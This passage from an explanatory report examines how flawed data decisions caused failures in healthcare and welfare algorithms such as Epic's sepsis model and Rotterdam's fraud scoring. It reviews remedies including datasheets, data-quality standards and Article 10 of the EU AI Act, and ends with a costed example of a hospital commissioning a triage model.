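It is hard to tell who made these decisions and what support they had. The studies of the cost and sepsis programs do not identify the people who chose the labels, and Epic's training data came from three unnamed healthcare organisations. A COVID-19 paper lists its authors, but they may not be the people who assembled the public dataset. Rotterdam's files are more informative. The unused test suggests that somebody had thought about bias, but it does not show whether that person lacked time, authority or a manager's interest.

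### Selection and hindsight

A failure has to be found before it can be studied, and finding one usually requires access to the system or its data. Obermeyer and colleagues had an unusual dataset with both the program's predictions and patients' later health. The Michigan researchers worked at a hospital that stored the sepsis scores. Lighthouse contacted dozens of public bodies, and only Rotterdam handed over its model and code. The city refused to release the training data, which the journalists got only because the city had accidentally left it in the code of a web page. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), other Dutch municipalities also score welfare recipients but withhold the details, citing privacy and intellectual property.

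An organisation that shares its records can therefore look worse than one that keeps them secret. Rotterdam's model may be typical, unusually bad, or better than many that nobody has seen. Famous cases also tend to involve widely used systems, because researchers have more reason to test them and journals to publish the results.

Successful projects rarely get as much attention as failed ones. Suppose 100 hospitals train models on billing codes and ten of the models fail badly. Investigators study those ten and find that all were trained on billing codes. The codes look like the cause, although the other 90 hospitals used them without a serious problem. To learn how risky the codes are, researchers would need to compare the failure rate at these 100 hospitals with the rate at hospitals that used other labels.

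Hindsight is as much a problem here as it was in the interviews with practitioners. The best protection is an experiment like that of Obermeyer and colleagues, who replaced the cost label. The experiment makes their explanation much stronger than one that only seems plausible after the event.

The evidence for a single cause is weaker in the other cases. Epic changed the labels and the type of model, and let hospitals train the model on their own data, so the better results do not show how much the original labels mattered. Amsterdam changed several things that critics would have blamed, and its model still treated some groups unfairly. The city may have missed another bad data decision, or perhaps no available records could have supported a fair and useful prediction.

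### What incident reports and internal records would add

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on Epic's sepsis model. The entry consists of news reports such as the one from Becker's, so it covers a failure journalists had already reported. STAT's newsletter noted that no independent system monitors the model across hospitals or reports problems with it.

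If hospitals and public agencies had to report incidents, researchers would learn about failures that never reached the news. Reports of near misses, such as a team discovering duplicate scans the week before launch, would be especially useful because they would show which checks catch problems, while disasters mostly show which checks failed. To establish how common failures are, researchers would also need to know how many systems were in use and how many people each one had scored.

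Some harms would still go unreported because the people affected have no way of noticing them. A nurse can report a sepsis alarm that keeps going off for no reason, but when the cost program ranks a patient too low, the patient never gets an invitation, and neither the patient nor the doctor has any reason to suspect a mistake. To find this kind of error, someone has to compare the scores with people's later health.

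To help correct for hindsight, investigators could search internal records for what a team knew when it made a decision, including the labels it had considered, any objections, early test results and its reasons for going ahead. If Rotterdam's developers had warned a manager about the shortage of young people in the data, that would point to a problem with authority. If nobody had counted them, better training or a routine check might have helped.

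Rotterdam refused to give journalists the fraud labels because of privacy, but an auditor working inside the city's systems could have calculated error rates for each group and released only the totals. Labels from the city's random checks would be the most useful for this, because neither the model nor an anonymous tip influenced who was checked.

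## Remedies and the evidence that they work

Optum tested a new label for its care-management program, and the change removed most of the racial gap it was meant to fix. This is one of the clearest before-and-after results for a data repair, but the company already knew what was wrong. Most proposed remedies have a harder task because they must get a team to notice a bad decision while it is still easy to change. Researchers have tested only a few of these remedies, usually with few people and without following the data into a working system.

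### What a datasheet contains

A datasheet is a set of written answers about how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a description of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several of these questions would have been useful to the hypothetical team that built the eye-disease model.

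| Stage | Question (shortened) | Decision it would raise in the eye-disease project |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Is the sample representative, and how did you check? | Using four clinics and nobody who avoids screening |
| Composition | Do you recommend a data split, and why? | Splitting by photograph or by patient |
| Collection | Who collected the data, and what did they earn? | Relying on clinic staff who do this on top of their jobs |
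| Cleaning and labelling | Did you save the raw data as well? | Overwriting the dusty originals |

Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, then answering each group at the relevant stage. An engineer who reads the question about raw data in advance can keep the dusty photographs, instead of first seeing the question after they are gone.

Gebru and colleagues worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they warn against using them as a checklist. They also oppose automating the process, because they want dataset creators to reflect on their work. A datasheet will repeat any mistakes a team makes about its data, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove what is in a dataset.

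### Whether datasheets help engineers notice problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested the effect on readers. Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning, including engineers and students, a fictional assignment from a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs, about 71% of men and 89% of white people. Boyd chose this imbalance deliberately because it could make a model less accurate for the underrepresented groups.

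Eleven randomly chosen participants also received a datasheet. Everyone thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning how to use the data. Boyd then interviewed them and asked directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

| When participants first mentioned an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
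| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 11 people in the datasheet group spoke up, compared with four of the 12 in the other group. This difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect and all 11 people who spoke up would have done so anyway, random assignment would still put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

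The test was also easier than real work. Boyd wrote the datasheet, which stated that the data were heavily male and white and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use. Four of the seven first raised an issue while reading it. A team that has overlooked a problem can't describe it in a datasheet. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about racial bias and policing.

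One participant read the whole datasheet but jokingly dismissed much of it, until reaching the answer that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The participant then began "to feel uncomfortable" and to think beyond the immediate task. Another took some comfort from the datasheet's existence, assuming that somebody must already have discussed the concerns, but still read it critically, which a less careful reader might not have done.

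All 12 people without a datasheet had mentioned an ethical issue by the end of the interview, but five did so only when the interviewer asked directly. Asking a colleague whether they see any ethical or legal problems takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do this as well as provide a datasheet. However, mentioning a problem only when asked is weaker evidence that the person would act on it. Boyd's study stopped at the planning stage, so it doesn't show whether either group would have built a better dataset.

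### Why practitioners find documentation burdensome

The people who write datasheets may benefit less than Gebru and colleagues hoped. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer datasheet questions about data they knew. The practitioners had largely improvised their existing documentation. They often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and they didn't connect the questions with the harms that responsible AI is supposed to prevent. They wanted documentation to fit their existing tools and to be automated wherever possible.

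This conflicts with the advice against automation, but a team can divide the work. A program can count missing values, list file formats and record the date of each change more reliably than a tired engineer. A person still has to explain why the team excluded blurred photographs or chose a particular label. Automating the counts would leave more time for these explanations, but the team has to set that time aside, or people will copy explanations from the last project.

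### Shared criteria for data quality

Readers of a datasheet must decide for themselves whether its answers are good enough. The STANDING Together initiative tried to agree on more of these standards in advance for health data. It published 29 recommendations in December 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen concern documentation, including who is in the data, who is missing and how the creators assigned categories such as ethnicity. The other 11 are for people who use the data, who should identify groups that a system might serve badly and then compare its performance across those groups.

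These comparisons could reveal that a skin-cancer model misses more cases on dark skin. They are less reliable at detecting a bad proxy label, since a comparison based on costs would have found little wrong with the care-management program. The recommendations rest on consensus, which is evidence of what experts consider important but doesn't show that following them leads to fairer care.

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any field. Its parts deal with terminology, measures, management, processes and governance, and a technical report covers visualisation. The part on processes (ISO/IEC, 2024) includes guidance on labelling training data. The part on governance (ISO/IEC, 2025) is for the people who run an organisation, so it could help where managers have never taken responsibility for data.

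An organisation that follows much of this series must still choose its own thresholds, because the management part from ISO/IEC "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". Leaving that choice to the organisation fits the idea that quality depends on purpose, but two hospitals could both follow the standard and accept very different data. To learn whether the standard prevents cascades, researchers would need to compare similar projects that adopt it at different times.

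More specific European criteria are being developed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a planned standard, prEN 18284, with metrics for the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets. Work on the standard began in September 2024.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some data criteria legally binding for high-risk systems. Under Article 10, anyone who trains a model for such a system must judge the training, validation and test data by what the system is meant to do. For that purpose, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people affected and, as far as the purpose requires, reflect the setting in which the system will operate.

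The full wording, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers how developers manage the data. Their practices must address:

- design choices, and where the data came from;
- the original purpose of collection, if the data are personal;
- labelling, cleaning and other preparation;
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
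- whether enough suitable data are available;
- possible biases, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them;
- gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

The requirement to formulate assumptions is the most relevant to bad proxies. A developer who had to write "we assume that medical spending measures medical need" might have questioned it, and a regulator could have questioned it later. But a developer could also write the sentence without questioning it. Regulators will also have to decide what counts as "sufficiently representative".

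As of December 2026, Article 10 doesn't yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending text (Council of the European Union, 2026) gives delays in standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

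A system already in use on its compliance date is exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A flawed dataset could therefore stay in use for years after the rules begin to apply.

The Omnibus also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the earlier exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Organisations that use those systems, and those that develop or use other AI, can now rely on it too if the processing is strictly necessary and other data won't do. This could help a hospital compare error rates between ethnic groups. However, the organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, so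 it may have to collect the data again to repeat the test a year later.

### Credit, expertise and ownership

Conferences can give data work more credit by publishing it. Since 2025, the NeurIPS datasets track has required papers that introduce a dataset to include a Croissant file and to give reviewers access to the data. Most of the papers it accepted that year had such a file, so a conference can evidently get authors to supply one. Finding out whether the requirement also leads to more careful labelling would require checking the labels in datasets from before and after the change.

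Researchers also get more publication credit for releasing a new dataset than for maintaining an old one. A curator who spends a year correcting labels in a widely used collection may have little to submit. Conferences could accept substantial corrections as papers, and employers could count them in promotions. Researchers could test the effect by comparing how often dataset creators fix reported errors before and after these changes.

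Some direct evidence supports involving domain experts. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) worked with American school social workers who used chatbots to prepare for meetings with teachers. The researchers wanted realistic prompts to test whether a chatbot could suggest good questions for those meetings. They drafted a form specifying who would write the prompts, what the chatbot should do and which details could vary, such as the people involved and a child's behaviour. Six social workers helped refine the form, and a language model then used the completed version to write the test prompts.

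Six experts from the organisation later compared five of these prompts with five from a simpler method, and consistently found the guided ones more realistic. The simpler method also used examples written by experts, so the result favours detailed guidance over a brief description and a few samples. However, the comparison was small, and the views of the reviewers' own organisation had shaped the form. It also measured realism, and a realistic test doesn't necessarily reveal more of a chatbot's mistakes.

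The same study's coverage measure gives each expected group of prompts a penalty between 0 and 1, highest if the group is absent, and subtracts the average penalty from 1. If the form implies 20 groups and five are missing while the rest are well represented, coverage is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. The measure can show that a test has no prompts about guardians, for example, but if the experts forgot to put guardians on the form, the test could score 1 without mentioning them.

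Evidence on paying and training data collectors is weaker. Sambasivan and colleagues heard in interviews that some field workers who were paid per task made up data, while partners who received live quality indicators began to notice problems during collection. These accounts suggest paying people for the time that careful recording takes and giving them feedback, without a bonus for each completed form. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning clinics to paid time, feedback, both or neither, then comparing a sample of their records with independent measurements.

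Another proposal is to make someone responsible for the whole data chain. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that organisations assign an owner to the evidence connecting a dataset to a model's behaviour and decisions, as well as to each dataset. The records would include the data's origin, permitted uses, age and coverage, and how far anyone had verified them. A person with this role could have asked Epic's developers why a sepsis label depended on doctors' orders, or made sure Rotterdam ran its unused bias test. The proposal comes from interviews, and Gopinath and colleagues say it still needs evaluation in real companies. An owner without the authority to delay a launch might be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

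### Objections to these remedies

Sceptics worry that documentation will become box-ticking, and some tools' definitions of success support that worry. In the format that Muthu and Shalen propose for medical images, an annotation record can pass the automatic check with only an annotator's identity and the name of a tool. They set the threshold low so that a reviewer could see what was missing and ask for more. But they also suggest that buyers could use a pass as an "objective dataset acceptance criterion". A hospital that did so could accept images without knowing whether the annotator was qualified.

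Requiring evidence makes box-ticking harder. Hutiri and colleagues gave a stronger mark to claims backed by evidence, but they still leave the final judgement to an auditor. A buyer can take the same approach by asking for the labelling instructions and 50 randomly chosen items with every annotator's vote. Checking these takes longer than reading a certificate, but a supplier can't satisfy the request by filling in a field. Boyd's experiment gives some reason to think an honest "no" on a form can make a reader stop and think. The sceptics are right about pass marks, but documentation can still be useful.

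Standards could also fix one group's categories in place. In the Sofia labelling project, the client's list of ethnicities had no category for people from the Middle East. If a standard included such a list, companies would have a reason to copy it and annotators would find it even harder to object. The current rules mostly avoid this by regulating how organisations make decisions. Article 10 refers to a system's purpose and setting, and STANDING Together asks creators to explain their categories. The risk will grow as standards bodies add metrics, because a score for representativeness requires a list of groups.

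Projects such as the feminicide workshops and Tattle's list of slurs have shown that people affected by a dataset can revise its categories. Revision takes time and money, and makes the data somewhat harder to compare with older data. A standard could allow for such revisions by requiring a date for the next review and a record of who asked for changes.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that better AI will make much manual curation unnecessary. Good evidence supports part of this. GPT-5 performed slightly better than the best of the paid detectors on political deepfake images, AI agents helped trace the history of 128 datasets, and researchers who had used AI annotators said these tended to make fewer errors than people. Truong and colleagues could use language models to turn one completed form into as many test prompts as they wanted.

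Automatic cleaning has a weaker record. In Yeh and Li's experiments on preference data, it made the model worse more often than not. Those experiments used older models, and newer ones will probably do better. A stronger model may also detect suspicious labels when prompted to check for them.

A more capable AI doesn't correct a wrong goal, such as predicting cost instead of need, or supply a measurement that nobody took. As AI improves, it makes sense for people to spend less time correcting individual rows and more time deciding what to predict and identifying which patients are missing and what evidence would prove the labels wrong.

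### A hospital commissions a triage model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that ranks patients arriving at its emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. The hospital has a main site with 150 arrivals a day and a smaller one with 50. About 3% of patients become critically ill within a day. An outside company will train the model on three years of records. All four types of cascade described by Sambasivan and colleagues could occur. The costs below are rough estimates for this invented hospital.

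| Type of cascade | How it could start | Remedy most likely to catch it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | The smaller site's new finger sensors give low readings on cold hands | A trial at both sites in which staff don't see the scores | 12 weeks' delay and an analyst's time |
| Too little domain expertise | The company treats admission to intensive care as proof of urgency | Clinicians review the label before training | About 70 hours |
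| Conflicting rewards | Nurses under pressure to cut waiting times enter a standard breathing rate without counting | Paid time for counting, or a model that doesn't use breathing rate | About 1,200 nurse hours a year, or possibly some accuracy |
| Poor documentation across organisations | "Arrival time" means the ambulance's arrival at one site and registration at the other | A datasheet and an owner who hears about changes | Two weeks of work, then a day a month |

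The hidden trial takes 12 weeks because the smaller site sees only about 1.5 critically ill patients a day. Four weeks would provide 42 cases. If the model found 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, too wide to detect a moderate sensor problem. Twelve weeks would provide 126 cases and reduce the margin to about seven points. A datasheet could record that the two sites use different sensors, but it wouldn't show how much this affects the model.

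The clinicians' review covers a different weakness. The company's label would count patients as not urgent if they died before reaching intensive care, or if they avoided it because a nurse spotted the danger early. If two clinicians each reviewed 300 past cases at five minutes per case, they would spend 50 hours in total. If they disagreed about 60 cases, discussing each for ten minutes would add another 20 hours of their combined time. The sample has to include patients who never went to intensive care, because the mislabelled cases are among them.

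Measuring breathing rates accurately is the most expensive remedy. One extra minute for each of 73,000 visits a year comes to about 1,217 hours, or roughly three quarters of a full-time job. Before paying for this, the hospital should ask the company to train a second version without breathing rate and compare the two on the cases that clinicians reviewed. If they perform about equally well, the hospital can leave breathing rate out of the model. A datasheet would probably not reveal this problem because the column has no gaps, and a nurse would be more likely to explain why so many patients are recorded as breathing 16 times a minute.

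Documentation is the best remedy for the confusion over arrival times, and one of the cheapest. Whoever writes the datasheet has to speak to staff at both sites, since each group may not know that the other uses the term differently. The owner's job continues after launch, because if the ambulance service changes its software, someone has to tell the company before the new timestamps reach the model.

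The hospital can't rely on Article 10 to make the company do any of this. Emergency triage is on the Act's Annex III list, so the requirements apply to such systems from 2 December 2027, although software that also counts as a medical device may fall under the 2028 date. If the model goes into use in mid-2027, they may not apply until its design changes significantly, or until August 2030 if it is intended for a public authority. The hospital should therefore put its demands in the contract, including access to the label definitions, the original records and a version of the model for the hidden trial.

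If the company can adopt only one remedy at first, it should choose the clinicians' review. Without it, the company could use intensive care admissions to score the hidden trial as well, and a model that ranked the wrong patients first would pass.
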